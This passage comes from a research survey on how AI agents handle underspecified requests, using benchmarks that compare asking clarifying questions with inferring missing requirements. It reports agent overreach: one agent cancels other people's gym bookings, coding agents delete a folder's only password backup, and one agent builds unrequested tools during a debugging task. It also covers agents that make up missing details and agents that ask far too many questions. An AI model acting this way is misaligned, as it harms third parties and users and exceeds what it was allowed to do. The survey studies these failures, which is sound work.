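The types depend on the knowledge that would resolve the ambiguity, which is an improvement on sorting by grammar. A linguist would classify an unclear object and an unclear location differently, but the robot may need to ask about both. Ivanova and colleagues base the distinction on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation say as much as the other person needs. A cook who asks for a salad doesn't mention washing the vegetables, because everybody knows to do it. If the cook wants them unwashed, the cook is responsible for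 saying so.

This is a good argument for letting the agent act on common sense, but it works less well for preferences. Many people would not care which mug their coffee came in, so asking them would have almost no value. AmbiK nevertheless marks a robot as wrong if it pours without asking. Each ambiguous task has exactly one interpretation that the user intended, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes requests such as "Bring me something sweet", which several foods would satisfy. They also criticise SaGC, a dataset of robot commands, for treating "cook something delicious" as ambiguous when the robot could resolve it without talking to anyone. The same criticism applies to AmbiK's mug tasks when the user would accept any of the mugs.

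The scoring of safety is also cruder than the definition. The expected number of questions is one for every preference task and zero for all others, so a robot that checks whether a plate is microwave-safe loses as much credit as one that asks which appliance makes toast. Yet under a value-of-information rule, even a small doubt about safety can justify a question, because a wrong choice can do so much harm.

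Ivanova and colleagues tested five simple methods, three of them based on conformal prediction, the technique behind the robot planner KnowNo. The robots typically asked about nearly everything or nearly nothing, whatever the type of ambiguity. The models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about agents in 2026.

### Approval and impossible requests

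AppWorld-UL applies a similar scheme to apps for shopping, email, music and payments. In its main example, a user wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds that the user recently ordered several shirts, so it has to ask which one to return. It then finds that the larger size is out of stock and has to tell the user. Finally, it sees that the price of the replacement has gone up and has to get approval before paying.

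Chen and colleagues built 516 such tasks by altering older ones that an agent could complete alone. To make a request unclear, they removed a detail from the instruction or added a second plausible item to the app. To make it impossible, they removed something the request relied on. To make it require approval, they added a condition or a cost that should make the agent check first. In one task, the user's brother has sent money for a list of purchases, but the amount doesn't match the total. If the agent points this out, the user checks with the brother and learns that he forgot to mention a paper shredder.

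Since Chen and colleagues made each change themselves, they know exactly what the agent has to learn. They store this information as question-and-answer pairs, which a language model uses to play the user. When the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. A task counts as a success only if the final state is right and the agent asked every required question, so an agent that guessed and returned the right shirt without asking would fail.

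The approval tier fits the value of information better than it fits ambiguity, since the request may have a single clear reading. The agent knows what to do but is uncertain whether the user still wants it, which was also LookOut's problem. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that the user would accept a higher price, and a wanted purchase is worth 10. If the item is non-refundable and an unwanted purchase is worth −50, buying without asking is worth 9.5 − 2.5 = 7. Asking first is worth 9.5, because the agent buys only after a yes, so the question adds 2.5. If the shop accepts free returns and an unwanted purchase is worth −1, the question adds just 0.05. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why an agent that is almost certain of the user's wishes might still need to check.

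An impossible request doesn't usually end in refusal either. One AppWorld-UL task asks the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. The agent is expected to report the problem. The user then supplies the right address, and the agent finishes the task.

The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6 percent of all tasks. It succeeded on 61.8 percent of impossible requests, 60.8 percent of those that needed approval and 50.0 percent of underspecified ones, but only 35.7 percent of tasks that combined two or three of these problems. Newer models have since scored higher.

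A separate experiment with GPT-5.5 suggests that much of the difficulty lay in interacting with the user. The agent succeeded in 41.8 percent of tasks in the normal setting. When it received all the user's answers at the start, it reached the right final state in 78.1 percent. When the simulated user refused to reveal anything, the figure was 12.8 percent, so guessing rarely worked. Some agents never noticed the problem, some noticed it but made up the missing information, and some asked questions too vague for the user to help, like the agent that asks the host only about all-day access.

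AppWorld-UL leaves a large part of the tiered rule untested, because every task requires at least one question and none contains a harmless choice that the agent should make alone. Chen and colleagues also don't penalise extra questions, because some may be reasonable even if they are not on the list. That is fair to careful agents, but it also lets an agent ask about every detail without penalty. In successful runs, between 80 and 91 percent of the agents' questions were ones the task required, so over-asking was modest there. In failed runs, the share was only 40 to 47 percent.

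### The developers' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents include something like the consequential-ambiguity rule. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The value-of-information formula measures something close to this sensitivity. If the agent would do the same thing under every plausible assumption, it has no reason to ask.

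According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added two other principles in September 2025 that limit what an agent may do without asking. An agent should stay within the scope of autonomy it has explicitly or implicitly agreed with the user, as a consultant works to a contract. It should also minimize irreversible actions, disclose them and prefer methods the user can reverse. The first principle applies to the procedure's permission step and the second to its comparison of outcomes.

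However, OpenAI doesn't want its agents to stop to ask about every missing detail. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says an agent is expected to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI has revised the Model Spec more than once since October 2025, and the changes it announced in August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities.

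Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, focuses more on the time lost by waiting. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid delays, such as asking a question while it continues with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

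Both companies thus accept that an agent may make a reversible choice and tell the user instead of asking. This helps only if someone notices in time to reverse the choice. For the smart lock, the agent could give the guest access for the morning and immediately tell the host how to change it. If the host reads the message at once, a wrong guess does very little harm, and the question is worth less than the table suggests. But if the host is on a plane, the guest may be locked out in the afternoon.

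These rules are sensible instructions for a model but incomplete as a test oracle. A tester can't decide from "as appropriate" whether a particular question was appropriate, and neither company attaches utilities or thresholds to its rule. So two careful testers could read the same rule and expect different responses to "book a room".

### Asking when the user's patience is limited

People answer only so many questions, so an agent also has to choose which are most worth asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to do this for image generation. If a user asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the table's wood. For a furniture advertisement, the table probably matters more. Their method starts from a version of the value-of-information formula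 that averages over the possible answers to each question, so it also covers answers that settle only part of the uncertainty.

The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate facts and hid between 1 and 15 of them. The assistant, built on the small open model Qwen3-8B, saw only a short request based on the remaining facts. It could question a simulated user who knew the full description before writing its own description of the picture. Its reward was the share of hidden facts it recovered.

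When the assistant could ask one question per hidden fact and the simulated user answered every question, training raised recovery from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Without questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6 percent and the untrained one 14.8 percent, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

In another condition, the assistant decided after each answer whether to ask another question, with a limit of twice as many questions as there were hidden facts. The trained versions usually stopped too soon, and their recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than with a fixed number of questions. This weakness matters because the tiered rule is mostly about whether to ask.

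The researchers then tested the assistant on 76 people, who each described six pictures for it to reproduce and could stop answering whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one, yet the trained assistant's descriptions and images moved closer to the originals. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, but a round took 440 seconds on average, compared with 534 with the untrained one.

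This is encouraging evidence that models can learn to ask better questions, but it only partly tests whether they can tell which questions matter. Facts that a language model rated as more important were more likely to be hidden, but the reward for recovering each hidden fact was the same. The assistant therefore had little reason to ask about the most important facts first. This may be why a second version, trained with simulated users who lost patience, did no better with impatient users than the first (65.9 against 69.1 percent recovery).

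The task also didn't let participants be indifferent, because they had a picture in front of them and almost every question had a right answer. But a person who asks for "a picture of a family at breakfast" may not care what wood the table is made of. Pranav M R and colleagues recognise this and call for tests with changing preferences, tolerable variation and decisions that users want the assistant to make, all cases in which an agent has to know when not to ask.

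### When nobody knows the utilities

An obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. No host has told the agent that unwanted all-day access is worth 2 out of 10, and a tester who assigns such values might be putting a private opinion into a formula. Users could also disagree, since one may care greatly about which room they get while another may not notice.

The objection is right about exact values, but a tester can often apply the rule without them. Suppose the other lock numbers stay the same, *v* is the utility of all-day access when the host wanted only half a day, and asking lowers utility by 1. As long as *v* is at least 0, granting the whole day is still the best guess, and asking raises expected utility by 8 − 0.8*v* before subtracting that 1. The agent should therefore ask unless *v* is above 8.75, and the case for asking is even stronger if *v* is negative. The tester only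 needs to know that a host would find unwanted access clearly worse than the right hours, not whether *v* is 2 or 5.

The same calculation for the rooms puts the boundary at 8.5. If the wrong room is worth more than that, the agent should book one without asking. When three rooms are similar, the wrong one is probably worth more than 8.5, while a room without the screen needed for a presentation is probably worth less. Some requests will fall close to the boundary, where the rule gives no confident answer. That is a reason not to score those requests strictly, but it does little to weaken the rule for other requests.

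Horvitz suggests a more practical approach, in which designers or users can set the thresholds directly instead of assigning a utility to every outcome. LookOut let users do either. A user might tell an agent to spend up to 50 dollars without asking, or always to check before giving anyone access to the house. Such settings still imply utilities, as Horvitz points out, but a spending limit is much easier to state than the utility of an unwanted shirt. Including these limits in the test also gives the agent a fair chance to follow them.

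Unreliable probabilities are a more serious problem, because a spending limit can't fix them. In AmbiK's experiments, the GPT models in particular tended to score their first choice much higher than the alternatives, so they seldom asked for help. An agent that is wrongly 99 percent sure the host means all day would calculate the value of asking as 0.08, using the same utilities as before. It would apply the rule correctly and still give the guest unwanted access for most of a day.

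## The view that the agent should infer what was left out

Users can't supply a missing requirement when asked if they don't know about it. On this view, the agent should infer the missing requirements from the request and from whatever it can inspect, and the tester should judge whether the result meets the user's real need. Liu and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, which they apply to agents that work on software and research projects.

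The idea is older than these agents. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) starts from the fact that a robot usually enters a place where people have already been acting, so the state of that place reflects what they want. That state is especially informative about side effects. For example, if a family has walked around the same vase for years, they probably don't want the robot to knock it over.

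### What the user states and what the task requires

In the example of the checkout that keeps timing out, the user asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements:

- Stated requirements are what the user asks for, from a partial and sometimes mistaken understanding. This user wants a second attempt at the payment.
- True requirements are what the finished work has to do, whether or not the user has thought of it. The shop also has to charge each order exactly once.
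- Inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones. The agent starts from the instruction and revises the estimate as it reads files and runs experiments.

If an agent follows the instruction literally, it builds the module, and the user discovers the unstated requirement when customers complain about being charged twice. A better agent first checks the request logs, finds that the payment has already gone through, and completes the order without charging the customer again.

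The test for success is strict. For each true requirement, Liu and colleagues define a function *r*ᵢ that equals 1 if the requirement holds in the project's final state *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is the product of these functions:

*U*(*x*) = *r*₁(*x*) × *r*₂(*x*) × … × *r*ₙ(*x*)

The product is 1 only if every requirement holds, so a module that recovers every failed payment but charges one order twice scores 0. An agent is "outcome aligned" if it scores 1 while the user's instructions are still incomplete.

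### How much users leave out

To find out how common such gaps are, Liu and colleagues took 100 random sessions from a public collection of work with coding agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered the collection for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Human annotators judged that 56 percent of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, they judged that an agent could have inferred 52 percent beforehand.

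The second figure is a generous estimate of what an agent could have inferred. The annotators counted a requirement as inferable if anything earlier in the session pointed to it, including errors that appeared only after the agent had started work. An agent could not have found all of these clues in the project at the outset, although it might have triggered some of the errors by testing early. The annotators also knew what the user later asked for, and a requirement looks more obvious once it has been stated. Even so, users had to supply nearly half of the later requirements themselves.

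Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, provide related evidence from 13,530 sessions in which a commercial coding assistant changed code. In about 53 percent of them, the user began with a clear symptom and no view of its cause. This ignorance is milder, though, because a developer who reports that exported dates are a day early knows exactly what the right dates are, even without knowing why the export is wrong.

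### The TiGanEval experiment

Liu and colleagues built *TiGanEval* to measure whether agents can find requirements that the user doesn't know about. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The incomplete instruction covers none of the five in 39 percent of tasks, one in 50 percent and two in 11 percent. Agents can question a simulated user, but the user has the same partial understanding and sends them back to the project when a question goes beyond it.

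Each agent worked under three conditions:

- Literal: the agent received the incomplete instruction and a prompt to treat it as the complete specification.
- Partial: the agent received the same instruction and a prompt to treat the user's messages as evidence.
- Full: the agent received the Partial prompt and an instruction that stated all five requirements.

The table shows how often the eight frontier models met all five requirements. The third column of figures gives the rate when a model can submit up to four times. After each failure, the simulated user describes one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice.

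| Model | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, up to four tries | Full, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
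| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

The models' first-try pass rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they had to infer requirements instead of reading them in the instruction. The all-or-nothing test makes this loss look larger, since an agent that met each requirement independently 70 percent of the time would meet all five only 17 percent of the time. The loss was still 23 to 43 points when measured by the share of individual requirements met. The eight models did not include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, two stronger models that Wu and colleagues tested the same month, so the best agents may lose less.

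Feedback helped mainly with the problems that the user reported. The models fixed 37 to 59 percent of these by the next submission, but met at most 18 percent of the remaining unstated requirements before anyone reported a violation. A report also describes only one violation of a more general requirement. In one task, the user reports a network connection that stayed open after a response ended, but the requirement also covers responses that fail and ones the caller abandons halfway.

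Liu and colleagues then examined 100 failed runs from the Partial condition, drawn from these eight models and four small ones, and assigned each run a main cause.

| What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25% |
| Ran a replay that displayed the violation, but never fixed it | 21% |
| Fixed the reported incident but not the rule behind it | 11% |
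| Followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10% |
| Never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5% |
| Broke a requirement it had already met | 4% |
| Broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24% |

The first five rows cover 72 runs in which the agent failed to use evidence. In many of these runs the agent already had the evidence, so telling agents to investigate more may not help much. Liu and colleagues tried adding a separate planning phase with three models, and it did not raise the success rate of any of them. More than half of the breakdowns came from the small models.

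Research tasks were harder, even with full instructions. An agent often discovers a missing software requirement when it runs the program, but leaving a control group out of an experiment doesn't cause an error.

### An oracle with one set of requirements

This view is simpler for the tester than weighing the value of asking a question, because the tester fixes one true set of requirements in advance and checks the final state against it. Many different programs can meet those requirements. On this view, a request is underspecified only when the available evidence doesn't settle what the agent should do.

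This view shifts the difficulty to constructing the test. In TiGanEval, human reviewers had to confirm that the agent could infer every requirement from the project and that the evidence "pins down a unique required behaviour". They repaired any task that failed this check.

One task shows how demanding the condition is. A manager wants a nightly report on services whose settings have drifted from the declared ones. If a problem clears up and then comes back, the program could reasonably reopen the old record or create a new one. The recorded runs show a new record being created, so the oracle requires that. However, past runs show only what a system did, and somebody still has to decide whether it was right. For example, a log may contain double charges, which the agent should not reproduce.

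Probably only a minority of real tasks with incomplete instructions meet the reviewers' condition. The 52 percent is a share of requirements, and a task qualifies only if the evidence settles every requirement it is missing. If a session is missing three requirements, and each independently has a 52 percent chance of being inferable, the chance that all three are is about 14 percent. Inferable requirements probably cluster in the same sessions, which would raise that figure. But a requirement can be easy to guess in outline even when the evidence doesn't settle its details.

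TiGanEval's tasks meet the condition by design. Language models removed requirements from the instructions of fully specified tasks, then built projects with records that reveal the missing requirements. In real projects, logs may be missing, out of date or contradictory. Yao, Wang and colleagues also warn that what a reader can infer from a prompt is "not directly observable", so a reviewer's agreement is only a proxy for it.

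*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) relies on the same proxy outside software. Its 205 scenarios, mostly built from actions on a phone, contain unstated requirements that reviewers unanimously considered discoverable and widely shared. The best model in February 2026 passed 48.3 percent of them, but the paper includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. In one scenario, a user at a medical appointment asks for Do Not Disturb, and the agent may need to let emergency contacts through. Many people would want that, but some would want silence, and the phone might not show which this user prefers.

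### Taste and preference

One objection is that a project seldom records its owner's preferences. TiGanEval avoids this problem by including only requirements that are necessary for "any reasonable owner of the project". That makes the oracle fair, but it leaves out everything on which reasonable owners differ. In SWE-chat, the most common type of user is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal while meticulously correcting the agent's work. Some of those corrections are probably matters of taste that the agent could not have learned from reading the project.

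The agent can't infer some other missing details either. The missing-constraints tasks in *AM-Bench* removed the warnings along with the rules, and in *HiL-Bench*, another test of incomplete instructions, only the user can supply the answers. In the smart lock example, the agent can't work out the guest's hours unless the host's calendar mentions the visit.

A defender can reply that projects record more taste than people think. A codebase has conventions for naming, structure and error handling, and new contributors learn them by reading it. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* assesses whether agents follow such conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 57.9 percent of the benchmark's tasks by the basic standard but only 34.7 percent by the "tasteful" one, so agents can still learn a lot from the taste that projects record. Under this view, an agent can still ask questions after reading the code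 if it couldn't find what it needed, as the Claude Sonnet models did in *Ambig-SWE*.

### Agents that do too much

An agent that infers more may also do more than the user wanted. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and a one-line request to look at the dependencies and help find the cause. He stepped away and returned to find it opening browser windows. It had devised its own way to take screenshots, built test pages to reproduce the bug, edited the application's templates to simulate a keypress, and written a small web server to collect measurements. Partway through, a safeguard switched the session to an Opus model, which found the two-line fix. The session would have cost about $12 at full price.

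Much of this was good work by TiGanEval's standard, because the agent kept experimenting until the evidence established the cause. Willison also found it fascinating, but he worried about how much damage such an agent could do outside a sandbox if somebody gave it malicious instructions.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026) use Willison's story as a warning in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, first published in *IEEE Spectrum*. They agree that users can never spell everything out and that a competent helper has to infer the rest. They propose measuring whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The measure covers two kinds of failure. An agent asked for coffee might buy a coffee plantation, which fits the words but not the intention. An agent asked to book a flight might book the right one by hacking the airline, which gives the user the right result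 at other people's expense. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Raghavan and Schneier describe a real case of the second kind, in which an agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

TiGanEval mainly tests for the first kind. Its five checks apply to the final state of the project, so they catch an unwanted action only if it violates one of the five requirements. Schneier and Raghavan would weight each failure by its harm. They would also measure whether the agent finished the job, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing or asking endless questions.

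Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured overreach on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of a set of passwords. Three of the four coding agents deleted the backup. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 percent of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state what it was allowed to do, and in none when the prompt did.

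The best reply is that these agents inferred too little. A careful person would see that the backup was the only copy and leave it alone, as the robot should with the vase. Limits on what the agent may touch are requirements too, and the agent can often infer them from its surroundings. This argument is persuasive for the backup, but it makes safety depend on the ability that TiGanEval found lacking. Permission controls don't depend on it as much. In the same study, agents on OpenHands, a framework that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent on the more permissive products.

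An agent can also infer what was left out and ask permission before acting on it. *The Genie Problem* (EHO Musings, 2026), a response to Schneier and Raghavan, recommends that the agent find the cause, propose the smallest reasonable fix and wait for approval. In the payment case, the agent would report that most timed-out orders had already gone through and suggest checking for a charge before retrying. The user could then make a decision that the original request gave them no reason to consider. But an agent that asked for approval of every small edit would be tiresome, and the article concedes that the hard part is distinguishing harmless local decisions from consequential ones.

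## How to tell whether an ambiguity is consequential

The views differ first on whether a tester can tell that a difference matters without knowing the particular user. On the interface view, the tester doesn't need to know the user, because the tool's parameter list determines the label. Liu and colleagues test only for requirements that any reasonable project owner would share, which assumes that some differences matter to everybody. But the value of asking a question depends on the particular user's utilities, which the tester usually has to imagine.

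A good way to measure an ambiguity's consequences would settle much of this disagreement. Researchers have tried removing a detail to see whether agents fail without it, asking people to judge, and having a model write several programs to see whether they behave alike.

### Removing a detail and running the agent

*LHAW*, which the AI data company Scale AI published in February 2026, starts from tasks with complete instructions and tests which details agents can do without.

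1. Extract segments. A language model picks out small pieces of information in the instructions, such as a file name or a date range, and labels each one as part of the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context.
2. Score them. The model rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly a wrong value would damage the task) and for guessability (how easily the agent could recover the right value). The priority of a piece is its criticality × (1 − guessability). An output file name that only the user knows might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
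3. Remove information. The model deletes one or two pieces, or replaces them with vague or generic words.
4. Run trials. An agent attempts the new version several times, typically three, and the benchmark's original checks record what it got right.

The label depends on *c*, the number of successful runs, and *S*, the set of distinct end states. An end state is a list of which checks a run passed and which it failed.

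- Outcome-critical: *c* = 0, so the agent never succeeds without the missing information.
- Divergent: *c* > 0 and *S* has more than one member.
- Benign: *c* > 0 and *S* has one member, so every run succeeds.
- New task: *c* = 0 and *S* has one member. A language-model judge must also find that all the runs reached the same answer and completed the task as now worded.

Suppose the full instruction is to export last quarter's unpaid invoices from the finance folder to overdue.xlsx, in euros at the 31 March exchange rate. The benchmark checks which invoices were exported, the amounts and the file name. The table shows four invented results.

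| Detail removed | What happens in three runs | *c* | Size of *S* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finance folder | The agent finds the folder every time and passes every check | 3 | 1 | Benign |
| "Unpaid" | Two runs infer it from the file name; one exports every invoice from the quarter | 2 | 2 | Divergent |
| The exchange-rate date | All three runs use today's rate; one also saves the file under the wrong name | 0 | 2 | Outcome-critical |
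| "Last quarter's" | All three runs export every unpaid invoice | 0 | 1 | New task, if the judge agrees; otherwise outcome-critical |

The researchers applied the method to 13 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm. Deleting details produced 233 candidate versions. In trials with Gemini 3 Flash, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Replacing details with vague words produced more outcome-critical versions (173), perhaps because an agent is more likely to notice a missing detail than to question a phrase such as "the file".

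The published set has 285 variants: 85 from TheAgentCompany and 100 each from SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how common each kind is in real work.

They then let agents question a simulated user who knew the original instructions, and divided each agent's gain in success by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, asking raised success by 32 percentage points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07. A language-model judge found over-asking in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 runs that included a question, compared with 8 to 22 percent for the other four models. The two Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. Newer models have since replaced all five.

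A high gain per question doesn't always indicate good judgement. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest in the study, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but it asked questions in only 18 percent of runs there and its success rose by just 4.8 points.

### What the trial labels depend on

An agent can follow a reworded request and still fail the original checks. In one of the office tasks, the user asks for a spreadsheet's header cells to be sky blue (#87CEEB). In one altered version, the user asks only for "an appropriate color". An agent that chooses pale grey has arguably followed that instruction, but the check still requires the original blue. Huang and colleagues score the vaguer tasks in *AM-Bench* the same way.

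The new-task label often can't catch such cases, though it is meant to. Suppose the original request named the corner room, and the altered one says "book any free room". Three rooms are free, and the agent picks one at random in each of three runs. The test checks only whether it booked the corner room.

- The chance that all three runs book the corner room is (1/3)³, or about 4 percent. The label is then benign.
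- The chance that only some of them do is about 67 percent, which makes the request divergent.
- The chance that none of them does is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. The request then counts as a new task only if all three runs booked the same room and the judge approves. Otherwise it is outcome-critical.

The user is equally happy in all of these cases, yet the method would classify the choice as benign only about one time in 25. The judge's instructions also require it to reject any answer that relies on an assumption not stated in the prompt. Choosing a colour could count as such an assumption, so three agents that all chose pale grey might still fail.

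Meeting rooms are a fair test of *LHAW*, even though it explicitly leaves out requests with several valid interpretations. Removing a detail can easily turn a clear request into one of these, and the trials don't reliably separate the two.

The definitions also overlap. Three failures with the same end state meet the numerical conditions for both "outcome-critical" and "new task", so the judge has to choose between them. End states are also coarse. They record only which checks passed, so three runs that save a file under three different wrong names have the same end state.

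An ambiguity's label can change with the agent, even when the user and the request stay the same, because one agent may easily work out a missing detail that another cannot. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 percent of them. GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and benign variant, as expected if its own runs determined the labels.

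Even with complete instructions, Gemini 3 Flash completed only nine of the 13 office tasks. Removing almost any detail from the other four would probably have led to three failures, whether or not the detail mattered. Results with the simulated user support this suspicion. On the outcome-critical variants from MCP-Atlas, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's success from 14 to 70 percent, which is good evidence that the missing information had caused most of the failures. On those from TheAgentCompany, asking raised it only from 7 to 20 percent.

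Three runs is also a small sample. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time will fail all three about 34 percent of the time (0.7³), which will make the request look outcome-critical.

The benign label seems more dependable. In all three benchmarks, every model solved at least 73 percent of the benign variants without asking. A tester has good reason not to require a question about a detail that agents reliably recover. Failures are harder to interpret because the trials don't measure how much the user would mind them. A misnamed payroll file and one with the wrong salaries would both count as failures.

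### Asking annotators whether a request is unclear

People can judge a request without running an agent, and they often agree. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), annotators decided whether descriptions of research ideas were ready to implement or had gaps that would stop a programmer. They agreed on 92 percent of the real ideas and 96 percent of the synthetic ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.84 for the real ideas and 0.92 for the synthetic ones.

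Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every item gets the same label. Five annotators checked 60 items for *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer. Their average agreement about ambiguity was 97.8 percent, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.589. With two possible labels, those figures imply that about 97 percent of the labels were the same, so the annotators had very few chances to show that they could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

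A tester can ask more directly whether an oracle demands too much. In *GRADUS* (2026), a study of what agents can learn from their environment, annotators judged whether test oracles were over-specified and agreed on 78.1 percent of the airline tasks and 84.6 percent of the retail tasks. Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.728 for airline, 0.821 for retail and 0.986 in a third domain. The airline sample was small, with a confidence interval from 0.461 to 0.897, but people seem able to recognise an unreasonably strict test.

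High agreement may also come from the instructions. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), annotators checked when in a conversation a task became answerable. The researchers had already marked each piece of information as essential or optional, and the rule was that a task is answerable once all the essential pieces have appeared. Agreement under that rule shows that the labels are consistent, but it doesn't test the researchers' choice of which information was essential. Vague instructions, in contrast, cause disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which examines judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, separates disagreement caused by the text from disagreement caused by unclear guidelines. Only the first kind is evidence that the text is ambiguous.

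Simply asking a language model whether a requirement is ambiguous is a poor substitute for using annotators. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models clear programming requirements and versions deliberately made ambiguous. Only about half of the requirements that the models called ambiguous actually were. For each type of alteration, there were as many clear requirements as ambiguous ones, so a model that called everything ambiguous would also have been right about half the time. Claude 3.5 nearly did this, flagging more than 96 percent of the ambiguous requirements in many of the tests, along with most of the clear ones. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may be better.

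Even perfect agreement that a request is unclear doesn't show whether the user cares about the ambiguity. For the models that applied the *Ambig-DS* checklist, judging this was mostly harder than judging whether the request was unclear. Annotators in the same profession may agree because they share assumptions that the user doesn't.

### Asking people what a text allows

Another approach is to show people concrete cases and see whether they disagree. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) do this for laws, policies and other rules. They treat ambiguity as disagreement about consequences, so a vaguely worded policy can score low if everyone applies it the same way.

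Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions about a policy and a case: does the policy permit this, and does it prohibit this? The rater's judgement *x* is 1 if the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if it prohibits the case and doesn't permit it, and 0.5 if the rater gives the same answer to both questions. If *m* is the average judgement across raters, the disagreement about that case is:

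*d* = 4*m*(1 − *m*)

*d* is twice the probability that two randomly chosen verdicts conflict, so it runs from 0 to 1. The policy's overall score, DELTA, is the average of *d* over all cases.

Suppose a household rule says that guests may come in "during the day", and a guest arrives at 7 pm in June. If five of ten raters say the rule permits this and five say it prohibits it, *d* is 1. If the split is nine to one, *d* is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If all ten say the rule neither permits nor prohibits it, *d* is again 1, although nobody disagrees.

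Dong and colleagues separate these situations by splitting *d* into two parts, raters' own uncertainty and the differences between raters. This helps decide whether an agent should ask, because the user can probably answer at once when people have firm but different views, but may not know the answer when everyone is unsure.

To validate the measure, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech and paired them with 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The researchers also built an automated version, in which GPT-5 generates cases and stakeholders and Gemini 2.5 Flash simulates the stakeholders' judgments. Its ranking of the policies correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking. This correlation is moderate and comes from a single topic, but it was well above the results from asking a model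 to rate ambiguity directly or from counting abstract words.

In a second test, the researchers wrote ten policies that looked ambiguous but should produce consensus, and ten that looked clear but should produce disagreement. The automated measure ranked the ten consensus policies as the least ambiguous, while a language model's direct ratings gave nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they acknowledge that someone could design one to defeat their own measure.

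The same procedure could work for requests to agents, with possible outcomes as the cases. Nearly everyone would say that "book any free room" permits booking the corner room, so that case would score close to 0, which is the right result and one that agent trials would often miss.

The lock example is harder because most hosts might agree that "give my guest access tomorrow" permits access all day and still be annoyed with an agent that granted it. To find a consequential ambiguity, the researchers would have to ask raters whether they would accept the outcome if they had made the request.

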